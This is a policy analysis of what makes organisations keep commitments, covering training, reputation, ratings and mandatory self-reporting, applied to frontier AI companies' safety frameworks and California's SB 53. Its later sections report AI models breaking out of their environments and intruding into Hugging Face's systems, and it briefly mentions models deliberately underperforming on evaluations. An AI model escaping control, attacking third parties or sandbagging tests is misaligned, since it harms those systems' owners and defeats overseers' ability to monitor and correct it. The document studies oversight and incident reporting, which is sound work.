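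Nike invited larger suppliers with which it had long relationships, and these might have improved anyway. The researchers found no sign that adopters were already improving faster than other factories in the two years before certification, and more frequent audits didn't explain the result. But when they allowed for separate trends in each country, the average gain fell from 0.29 of a grade to 0.21 and its statistical significance became borderline.

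The programme had no measurable effect in China, where nearly half of the factories were. Six of the 16 Chinese adopters had converted less than a third of their lines, so they may not have changed enough. Distelhorst and colleagues also suggest that lean production depends on workers speaking up, and Chinese workers had few independent channels for doing so. Sri Lankan factories didn't improve either, but most already had good grades.

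Nor did the training clearly improve health and safety. This is surprising if the training worked by making managers more competent, because competent managers should be better at storing chemicals and keeping fire exits clear. The gains came in labour grades, which depend mostly on pay and working hours. Distelhorst and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that a factory that has trained its workers to do more has more to lose when they leave, so it treats them better. (They don't rule out the other explanation, since a new fire exit costs more and takes longer than a corrected payslip.)

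If they are right, the best evidence that building capacity works partly reflects incentives, because the training gave managers both new skills and a selfish reason to follow rules they had been breaking. An AI company might respond the same way to a safety test that also helped it build better products. There is less reason to expect this if all the test could do for the company was delay a launch.

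### Which shortages frontier companies have

A company's excuse for not complying is most convincing when it lacks a reliable test, because it can't buy one that nobody has invented. OpenAI's missing test of long-range autonomy is an example. Even an established test can stop working, as when models complete all the tasks easily or deliberately underperform. The excuse would be weaker if a rival or an independent laboratory had a better test that the company hadn't tried.

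Companies are also short of time, though mostly by their own choice. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate new models, whereas earlier testers had months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can replace weeks of repetitive work, but it helps less with finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

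Clothing factories have a similar problem when buyers change orders late. A factory can't easily obey a limit on working hours when an order grows just before its delivery date, and some buyers admit that their late changes contribute to violations. In these cases the pressure comes from the customer, whereas an AI company sets its own release date, though competitors influence it, and decides which tests must come first.

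Specialists are scarce across the AI industry. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes people who understand such weapons, and a company that hires one from a rival doesn't add to the supply. Governments have a much worse shortage than AI companies. In 2020, about 60 percent of new American PhDs in machine learning went into industry and less than 2 percent into government, according to figures cited by Lawrence and colleagues. Companies could also share the cost of outside evaluators. A lack of specialists may partly explain why Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia left biological and chemical risks out of their published evaluations, but these companies are among the richest in the world.

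A lack of authority is the easiest shortage to fix, because granting authority costs no money. OpenAI's leaders can still overrule its Safety Advisory Group. A company might have good reason not to give its safety staff a veto, since they may be too cautious and someone has to weigh other considerations. But if safety staff advise a delay and the leadership refuses, the company has decided not to wait and can't blame the result on a lack of capacity.

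### Whether a rich company's shortage is a choice

A sceptic might object that a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to test it. OpenAI's history supports the objection. In July 2023, the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". After the Hugging Face breach in 2026, OpenAI found the computing power to extend its monitoring. The comparison is rough because the company had grown a great deal in between, but it suggests that the team's earlier shortage was due as much to priorities as to a lack of means.

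The objection is strongest for staff, computing power and time, which a company can move from one project to another within months. It is weaker for measurement, because doubling a research budget today won't produce a valid test of autonomy by next month's release, and some problems may remain unsolved however much a company spends. But companies have known since they wrote their first frameworks that their thresholds would need tests, so if a method is missing in 2026, that may be partly because of what they chose to fund in 2023.

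More spending might not be enough either. Among EU members, powerful states were the most likely to break the law, though capacity mattered too. Frontier companies resemble these states more than they resemble small Norwegian workshops. They have skilled staff and plenty of money, and can probably afford a fine more easily than most organisations.

A company that can't measure a danger can also wait, as OpenAI did with some of its work on Astra. Whether it develops a test in the meantime depends on how its framework treats uncertainty. It has a strong reason to develop one if a model counts as dangerous until a test shows otherwise, but it saves money by not doing so if the model counts as safe by default.

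## When reputation makes organisations keep their word

A company that can easily afford a fine may still worry about its reputation. The White House and Seoul AI safety commitments carried no legal penalty, so they relied on that worry. Studies outside AI suggest that publicity can change behaviour greatly if someone other than the company exposes the breach and the people who hear about it can punish the company for it. Few broken AI safety commitments seem to have met both conditions.

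### From a breach to a penalty

Suppose a paint factory promises its town that it will stop releasing solvent fumes by the end of the year, and then carries on. The broken promise will cost the factory something only if four things happen:

1. Someone notices. The factory has the only meter on the chimney, so the neighbours may not know whether the fumes have stopped.
2. Someone recognises it as a breach. The manager may explain that the promise covered normal production and not the monthly cleaning of the tanks.
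3. People blame the right factory. If three paint factories share a road, the town may blame all of them, or just the biggest.
4. Someone whose opinion has a price acts on it. Neighbours who buy no paint can be furious at no cost to the factory, but a large customer or a skilled chemist can hurt it by leaving.

The chain fails if any one link fails. If each of the four links held half the time, independently of the others, only one breach in sixteen would lead to a penalty. An organisation that stood to lose $1 million in sales would then face an expected loss of only $62,500 per breach.

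### Why a bad name may not spread

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argued that when a state breaks one treaty, the damage to its reputation is usually narrow in scope, whereas many scholars of international law have assumed that it extends everywhere. They give the example of a teenager who claims to be an expert at building websites but isn't. If he has just moved to the neighbourhood, you may decide not to let him look after your house either. If he has done other jobs for you reliably for years, you will probably conclude only that he can't program.

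Their explanation is that the burden of keeping a promise varies over time, and a state breaks a treaty when the burden outweighs the treaty's value to it. Other states should then lose trust in its other agreements only if the burden of keeping those varies similarly and the state values them no more than the one it broke. The United States, for example, could fall behind on its dues to the United Nations without worrying officials at NATO, where it had paid its bills.

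By this reasoning, reputation does most to make states keep trade and security agreements and least to make them keep environmental and human rights agreements, because breaches of the latter reveal little about a state's other commitments. New governments are an exception because they have no record that would let others judge each kind of commitment separately.

Downs and Jones support their theory with examples rather than a systematic test, and they accept that states may not be able to track one another's records as closely as the theory requires. But they found virtually no cases in the literature of a state that broke an agreement in one field and lost its reputation in every other field.

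### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

American workplace safety provides much firmer evidence that publicity can work. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. Each release named the employer, described the hazards, and went to local newspapers and the trade press.

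Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off as a natural experiment. A workplace with a fine of $41,000 is probably much like one with a fine of $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger fine. OSHA had also not disclosed the cut-off, so employers had no reason to negotiate a fine down to just below it.

Johnson then examined nearby workplaces in the same sector. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at those within five kilometres, which the 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* reports as a drop of 1.7 violations. The reduction was about 36 percent within ten kilometres and about 30 percent within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Workers also suffered fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much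 as a single press release did. OSHA still has to inspect a workplace before it has anything to publicise.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) reports that the nearby employers improved where unions were strong and not where they were weak. Unions more likely gave workers the power to use the bad publicity as an argument than employers simply feared inspectors. Every release also reminded employers that OSHA issues large fines, but a fear of inspectors should have affected both groups. Areas with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so this isn't conclusive. In a 2022 talk on *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson added that the effect was also larger in areas with robust local newspapers.

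Customers can also react to publicity about violations. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. A former OSHA director told Johnson that company lawyers had said their clients worried more about the press release than the fine.

### Poor environmental ratings

Private organisations can also publicise bad performance. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied environmental ratings that help investors choose socially responsible companies. It followed several hundred firms and made use of the rating agency's decision to extend its coverage, which gave some firms their first rating. Chatterji and Toffel expected poorly rated firms to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain.

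According to Chicago Booth Review (2015), firms with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none. The comparison with unrated firms matters because a firm that does unusually badly one year will often do better the next by chance, and in a simple before-and-after comparison that improvement would look like an effect of the rating. Chicago Booth Review also describes later research in which ratings affected the rated firms' peers, much as OSHA's press releases did.

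Public praise can lead companies to do less of what they were praised for. Companies cut their charitable giving by about 25 percent after the rating agency KLD began to recognise them for their generosity, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022). Companies that missed out on the recognition didn't change their giving. The researchers suspected that managers disliked the extra scrutiny, or worried that generosity would look like a failure to put shareholders first.

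### Climate targets that vanished

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined whether companies were penalised for publicly missing their climate targets, as they should have been if reputation reliably enforced promises. They identified 1,041 firms with long-term emissions targets ending in 2020, using reports the firms had sent to CDP, a body that collects corporate climate data.

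Of the firms, 633 reported meeting their targets and 88 reported missing them. The other 320 stopped reporting on the target before its outcome was known, though they continued to report to CDP. Some had replaced the target with a more ambitious one. But among the unreported targets whose results the researchers could calculate from disclosed emissions, 63 percent would have been missed. The pandemic explains few of these cases, because only 15 percent of the 320 firms stopped reporting on their target in 2020.

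The failures and disappearances drew little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 failed firms, and 26 of those firms acknowledged the failure. News outlets covered three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. The researchers found no significant change in the failed firms' share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or number of environmental proposals from shareholders, though with a sample of only 88 firms the study could have missed a modest penalty. Yet firms' media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when they announced the targets. Jiang and colleagues call this combination of early gains and no detected penalty an opportunity for a "free lunch".

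The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, which had all admitted them. Between the day before the article and ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8 percent and FedEx's by 4.2 percent, relative to their expected performance. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, since other news could have moved the shares, but they suggest that a failure can harm a company once people hear about it, and that a company that admits a failure may suffer more than one that quietly drops its target.

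Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that a data agreement with CDP prevents even the study's researchers from naming the firms whose targets vanished.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is in what the researchers measured. Johnson looked for changes in conduct, as did Chatterji and Toffel, while Jiang and colleagues looked for a penalty. The three cases also differ at almost every link.

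| Link | OSHA press releases | Environmental ratings | 2020 climate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An inspector found the violation | An agency assessed the firm | The firm could simply stop reporting |
| Recognising a breach | A regulator listed the violations and the fine | The agency turned the record into a rating | Readers had to find the old target and work out the result |
| Blaming the right party | The release named the workplace | The rating named the firm | Few people knew whom to blame |
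| Punishing | Workers could make demands and buyers could leave | Some investors chose firms by their ratings | Little detectable reaction |

In the first two cases, an outsider found poor performance and told people who could use the information. In the third, the company controlled most of the information. Jiang and colleagues found that targets failed and vanished less often in countries with more press freedom. This fits the explanation, though those countries also differ in other ways.

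The audience also has to want the promise kept. A later paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), examined 2,417 announcements of emissions targets and found that share prices tended to fall in response. They fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible. Shareholders seem to have expected credible targets to cost them money. The companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more, so investors' approval can't have kept them to their word. The paper points instead to expected climate regulation and to executive pay tied to environmental goals.

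### When one firm's accident hurts its rivals

Outsiders who can't tell firms apart may punish a whole industry for one firm's mistake, so each firm's reputation can depend on how the others behave. In 2002, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this shared reputation a "reputation commons", by analogy with a pasture that every farmer can use but none has enough reason to protect.

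Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), collected examples from earlier research of one company's problems hurting its rivals. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by an average of 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the founding chairman of an American nuclear industry body concluded that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

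A shared reputation makes each firm less careful. Suppose one of ten similar firms will have an accident unless it buys a $30 million safety system. The accident would cost the industry $100 million in lost sales, spread evenly across all ten firms. The system is worth buying for the industry, but the firm would be spending $30 million to save itself $10 million. In practice the firm at fault usually loses more than its rivals, which gives it more reason to buy the system, but its own loss may still be less than the system's price.

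A careful firm can't easily set itself apart from its competitors by publishing its own record. Lenox notes that outsiders can make little use of one firm's detailed data when its competitors publish nothing to compare it with, and that activists may target the firm because it has given them something to examine. Nike and Starbucks faced protests over conditions at their suppliers, though these were no worse than at their rivals' suppliers and in some cases better.

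Firms can respond by forming a joint programme, as the chemical industry did with Responsible Care. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less after the programme began. Given the programme's poor record on pollution, some of that benefit may have come from joining, whether or not members behaved better. King argues in *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* (Tuck School of Business, Dartmouth) that self-regulation will work only if outsiders reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones.

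This seems to conflict with Downs and Jones, who think that observers make fine distinctions, but the difference is mostly due to who the observers are. Governments that deal with each other for decades can distinguish one kind of promise from another, while the public may barely distinguish one chemical company from the next. Reputation is a weaker means of enforcement in both cases, because well-informed partners may treat a breach as irrelevant to their own dealings, and a poorly informed public may spread the penalty to innocent firms.

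### Who could punish an AI company

Outsiders can tell that an AI company has broken a promise when the breach is publicly visible, as with a missing system card, but not when the promise concerns insider threats or internal testing. Customers may also struggle to judge whether a company has broken its promise. In the dispute over whether OpenAI's February 2026 model needed misalignment safeguards, a customer would have had to study the company's framework closely to form an opinion. It is easier to know which company to blame, because there are so few frontier companies and most are well known, though a serious accident could still turn the public against the whole industry.

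Customers have a direct interest in whether a model is reliable and keeps their data private, but they have less reason to punish a company for breaking a promise to pause. A pause delays the product they want, and most of the victims of a catastrophe would be other people. By Downs and Jones's reasoning, a business can sensibly trust an AI company to honour its contracts even if it has abandoned a safety pledge, because the two promises are not equally hard to keep.

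Investors may prefer that a company break its promise. If shareholders value a company less after it makes a credible promise to cut emissions, they are unlikely to object when an AI company withdraws a promise that could have cost it months of sales.

Skilled staff have more power because frontier companies compete for a small number of them. They also see things that outsiders can't, and are the nearest equivalent to the unionised workers in Johnson's study. But it's hard to tell whether Jan Leike's public resignation from OpenAI changed the company's conduct, and agreements not to criticise an employer, like Meta's, can keep other staff quiet.

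Governments can impose the heaviest penalties, but they sometimes penalise a company for keeping to its own limits. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without prompt safety information. The letter carried no penalty. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

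Families have also sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots. These cases could be costly, but they concern harm to particular people, not a company's failure to follow its safety framework. A company could neglect its safeguards against biological weapons for years without giving anyone a reason to sue.

OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 are a more plausible example of reputation affecting behaviour, since they came within weeks of news of the Hugging Face breach. But fear of legal action and real concern about the next model's abilities could each explain the pauses just as well as embarrassment.

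### AI companies' grades over time

If ratings pressure AI companies, the companies' grades might rise from one edition of an index to the next. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index since December 2024.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
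| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | not covered | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not covered | not covered | D- | D- |
| Mistral | not covered | not covered | not covered | F |

Four of the six companies in the first edition had better grades by July 2026, and two had worse ones. Most of the improvement came in the first year. Between the last two editions, only Meta's grade rose, while those of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell. Meta began with the worst grade and has improved the most, as Chatterji and Toffel's results would predict. But xAI and DeepSeek also had poor grades and ended no higher than they started.

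Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, have been even less steady. The index rates companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models and their use. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025.

The rise in 2024 gives some direct evidence that an index can change behaviour. For that edition the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators. The researchers can trace those disclosures to their request instead of inferring an effect from the trend. The later fall is harder to interpret, because the 2025 edition changed its indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The researchers also found that the leading frontier companies ranked in the middle,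 and suggested that these companies wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but had little incentive to earn a high one.

Neither trend can show whether ratings make companies safer. Both indices have changed what they measure. In 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute added indicators for major incidents and military use, either of which could lower a company's grade even if its conduct stayed the same. A company can also raise its grade by answering the institute's survey, which improves its transparency but not necessarily its safety. Other pressures also grew over the same period. The institute links the companies' newer and fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

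A better test would copy Chatterji and Toffel's by comparing newly rated companies with similar ones that the index doesn't yet cover. Mistral received its first grade, an F, in July 2026. If it publishes a safety framework in the next year while comparable unrated developers don't, the grade will be one possible reason. Researchers would still have to separate the grade's effect from that of European law, and the index already covers most of the comparable companies.

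## What self-reporting and public disclosure change

Before OSHA could publicise a dangerous workplace, an inspector had to visit it. Where inspectors rarely go, outsiders depend on what an organisation reports about itself. Studies of water suppliers, mines, governments and chemical plants suggest that requiring or inviting organisations to report can improve their conduct, in the best cases by around a third. Reporting has achieved much less where the organisation decides whether it has anything to report, as New York City found with hiring software. California's AI law has a different gap, because its definition of a reportable incident did not cover the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

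### Three ways a report can help

A town's water supplier that has to report every failed test for bacteria might improve for any of three reasons:

- **Self-examination.** The engineer who compiles the figures notices that failures follow heavy rain, and finds a leak in the reservoir roof.
- **Outside pressure.** Residents read the report and complain to the mayor.
- **Targeting.** State inspectors can't visit every supplier, so they start with the ones that report the most failures.

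Reports can also go missing, leave out the worst news or find no reader.

| | No report | A selective report | An unread report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-examination | The supplier skips the tests and learns nothing | It samples the cleanest taps and comes to believe the results | A contractor writes it and no manager opens it |
| Outside pressure | Residents take silence for good news | It mentions a late form but not the dirty reservoir | It arrives with the bill and goes in the bin |
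| Targeting | Inspectors can't tell a clean supplier from a silent one | Inspectors visit the honest suppliers | It sits in an office that has no staff to read it |

Researchers also have to allow for a selection effect, because organisations that perform well have less to hide and may report more.

### Letters to water customers

Since 1999, American community water suppliers have had to produce a yearly report for their customers, listing the contaminants they found and any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail the report to them. Because this requirement depends on size, a well-run supplier can't volunteer its way into the group that must mail.

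Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this rule to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The large suppliers had been breaking a standard about once every two years. Mailing the reports cut large suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 percent relative to those of smaller suppliers, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

In a summary of their study, Bennear and Olmstead doubted that self-examination was the cause, because suppliers already had to report every violation to the state. Fear of losing customers also seemed an unlikely cause, because customers couldn't easily switch suppliers. The most likely explanation seemed to be that suppliers feared a political reaction.

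A national follow-up, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), made that less certain. The researchers analysed 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They paired suppliers above each size threshold with similar ones below it, matching on region, ownership, water source and past violations, and compared how the two groups changed. Disclosure reduced health violations by around 33 percent for at least four years. The effect was clearest at the lowest threshold, 500 customers, above which suppliers only had to publish their reports somewhere like a local newspaper. The researchers found little clear evidence that mailing the reports reduced violations further. The response also didn't depend on local income, education or politics, as it might have if angry customers had caused it. The researchers therefore thought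 it most likely that suppliers had learned how to prevent violations, though they had no data on what happened inside the suppliers.

The explanation that compiling a report taught suppliers how to do better also has a weakness. Suppliers with 500 customers or fewer had to compile one too, although they only had to hand it over on request, so they should have learned as much as the larger suppliers. Perhaps managers try harder when they know that anyone might read the results, whether or not anyone does.

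Some of the improvement may also have been only on paper. The main rule on bacteria allows a large supplier positive results in up to 5 percent of its monthly samples. A supplier with three positives out of 50 breaks the rule, but if it takes ten more samples and all are clean, it complies with three out of 60. Earlier research by Bennear and others had found suppliers sampling strategically to avoid violations. Checking for this nationally would have meant going through the paper files of more than 46,000 suppliers. Baker and colleagues could test for another tactic, adding more disinfectant, which kills more bacteria but creates by-products that may cause cancer. They found no sign of it.

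### Old records in front of new readers

American mines provide a cleaner test of outside pressure, because their safety records were already public. Mine operators had long reported them to a federal regulator, which posted them on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to repeat those records in their financial reports. They also had to file separately whenever an inspector issued an "imminent danger order", which signals an especially serious breach.

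Hans Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to disclose their safety records with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the requirement reduced safety citations by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. The study covered 151 registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. It counted citations per hour of inspection, so a change in how long inspectors spent at a mine shouldn't explain the result. Owners couldn't choose whether to disclose based on how safe their mines were. Registered companies differ from private ones, but a fixed difference wouldn't explain why the registered companies' mines improved relative to the others.

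The mines' managers and the regulator learned nothing new from the filings, so investors are the most likely cause. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in a filing, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. Funds that specialise in socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly. *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, a preliminary study of a single mining company by Awuah-Offei and colleagues, found no significant share-price reaction to the company's periodic safety disclosures, though routine figures are less alarming than a danger order.

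The mines report their own injuries and might have become more reluctant to record accidents. But citations, which inspectors write, fell by nearly as much. Productivity also fell by 0.9 percent relative to the other mines, which suggests that the companies were spending time on safety and not just on paperwork.

### Governments that report on torture

States that join the United Nations Convention Against Torture agree to report on their own conduct within a year and at least every four years after that. A committee of independent experts questions each government about its report and publishes recommendations. By the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 members had never sent a report, and another 37 had a later report overdue.

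Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, tested whether self-reporting reduces abuse, using data on 154 states from 1988 to 2014. They scored each state on torture, killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention, with higher scores meaning less abuse. Each additional review raised a state's score by about 0.235 standard deviations two years later. Argentina's score rose by a similar amount, 0.267, between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was purging the leadership of the police and the military. The effect of a single review, apart from the accumulated history of reviews, was barely distinguishable from zero.

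States choose whether to report, so selection is a serious concern here. In *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), Creamer and Simmons had themselves found that governments with more commitment to human rights and more capable institutions were likelier to report. Their later study tries to correct for this in two steps:

1. They estimated each state's chance of undergoing a review in each year from its wealth, political institutions, treaty commitments, past abuses and earlier reviews.
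2. They gave more weight to the states that had defied the prediction. A state with a 20 percent chance of a review that went through one anyway counts for more than a state with an 80 percent chance, because it has more in common with the states that stayed away.

This can't correct for things that nobody measured, such as a minister's private determination to end torture. Creamer and Simmons calculated that the result would stop being statistically significant if reviewed states were better by 0.1 for hidden reasons. That is about two-fifths of the estimated effect, so a moderate hidden difference would put the finding in doubt. However, the states that never reported started with better average scores than those that did, and the reporting states overtook them.

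Creamer and Simmons think the process works by helping people inside the country put pressure on their government. Campaign groups send the committee "shadow reports" that fill in what the government left out, and the committee uses them in its questioning. They also found signs that newspapers and legislators in Latin America had paid attention to the process. They expect much less of this in stable autocracies, where protest is dangerous. If they are right, even an evasive report can be useful, provided other people can see and answer it.

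### Factories that confess

Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives the penalty when a firm discovers its own violation through regular internal audits, reports it promptly and corrects it. Nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy between 1997 and 2003.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that firms which disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted their attention elsewhere. Because the disclosing plants had all volunteered, they compared them with plants that had similar records beforehand. In the paper's 2008 draft, which used a sample of 19,986 plants, they matched 688 disclosing plants with others in the same industry that had exactly the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years.

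After disclosing, plants had 20 percent fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than matched plants, about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. They also received 17 percent fewer inspections. Both changes were concentrated in plants with no recent citations, where releases and inspections each fell by 23 percent. Plants with a recent citation showed no clear improvement after disclosing, and inspectors kept visiting them about as often as before.

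Regulators therefore seem to have used self-reports sensibly, by reading them together with each plant's record, although they hadn't agreed on how to interpret them. One EPA inspector told the researchers that a self-report would make her less suspicious, while another thought that a plant with one mistake probably had more.

Matching can't show why a plant came forward. If it had just hired a conscientious manager, accidents might have fallen even if it hadn't come forward. The plants also report their own accidental releases, but underreporting could explain the result only if they became less honest after coming forward.

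The violations that firms disclosed were mostly minor, so the EPA learned least about the ones it had most reason to worry about. *Big field, small potatoes* reports that disclosed violations were more likely to involve paperwork, and less likely to involve emissions, than those the EPA found by its usual methods. This is partly because the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. Firms may also have kept quiet about the worst violations they found.

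### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on publication to keep hiring software fair. It applies to employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs in the city, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias within the year before using it, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

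Lucas Wright and colleagues tested the law in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 students search for the documents as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

The search can't show whether the more than 370 employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's narrow interpretation, the software's output has to be the only factor, outweigh every other factor or overrule a person's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets this test, and doesn't have to publish its decision. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may use it but believe that its recruiters have the final say, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this ambiguity "null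 compliance".

The few published audits were also hard to interpret. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The software may have been fair, but an employer with an embarrassing result could also have decided that the law didn't cover its software, without anyone outside knowing the result existed.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints and received two in two years. Rejected applicants seldom know whether software was involved, so few complaints are to be expected. The auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of them never reached the department. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the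 auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

The city could have learned much more from the same websites if every large employer had been required to say whether it used such software and, if it claimed an exemption, why. An employer that posted nothing would then have been in breach.

### What California makes AI companies report

SB 53 does define what AI companies have to report. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

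- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by reference to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

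Large developers must also send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. The law therefore depends on officials reading the reports and acting on them. Outsiders have few chances to challenge a developer's account, as campaign groups challenge governments' accounts with shadow reports on torture, although any member of the public may report an incident to the Office.

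When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report it. California said that the intrusion did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk, so it is easy to see why they didn't apply. The fourth, which covers deception, is a closer call. It has an exception for tests, but that may not apply here because the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. A developer could still argue that its models had attacked another company without deceiving the developer itself, or that the episode hadn't materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

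The public found out about the intrusion because OpenAI chose to reveal it, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Creamer and Simmons similarly found that governments are much more likely to report on torture when their neighbours do. It's encouraging that one company's disclosure can prompt others, but the public might not have heard about the other breakouts if OpenAI had kept quiet.

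Constantin also reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the intrusion. The reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring didn't cover every internal run. New York's law will shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but that won't help if nobody notices the incident or if the definition excludes it.

On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed to define these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

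The amendment would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, and a duty to monitor would address incidents that nobody notices. But OpenAI's definition fits that intrusion rather closely. It wouldn't cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety tests, because the sabotage wouldn't affect a third party. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a company's internal controls, but these would require companies to prevent such incidents rather than report them.

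State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. It would have fit the intrusion better, although OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had increased.

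In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues write that California needs to receive enough information about serious incidents and to decide how to sort through it. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more reports of near misses, which are useful for preventing disasters, but also more trivial reports, which would make the sorting harder. New York's experience suggests that a government can pass a disclosure law without being ready to use the information it receives.

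### Staff who can contradict the report

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a company has left something out of its disclosures. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. Outside auditors may do better at finding safety failures, but they see a company for only a few weeks at a time, while its staff are there every day.

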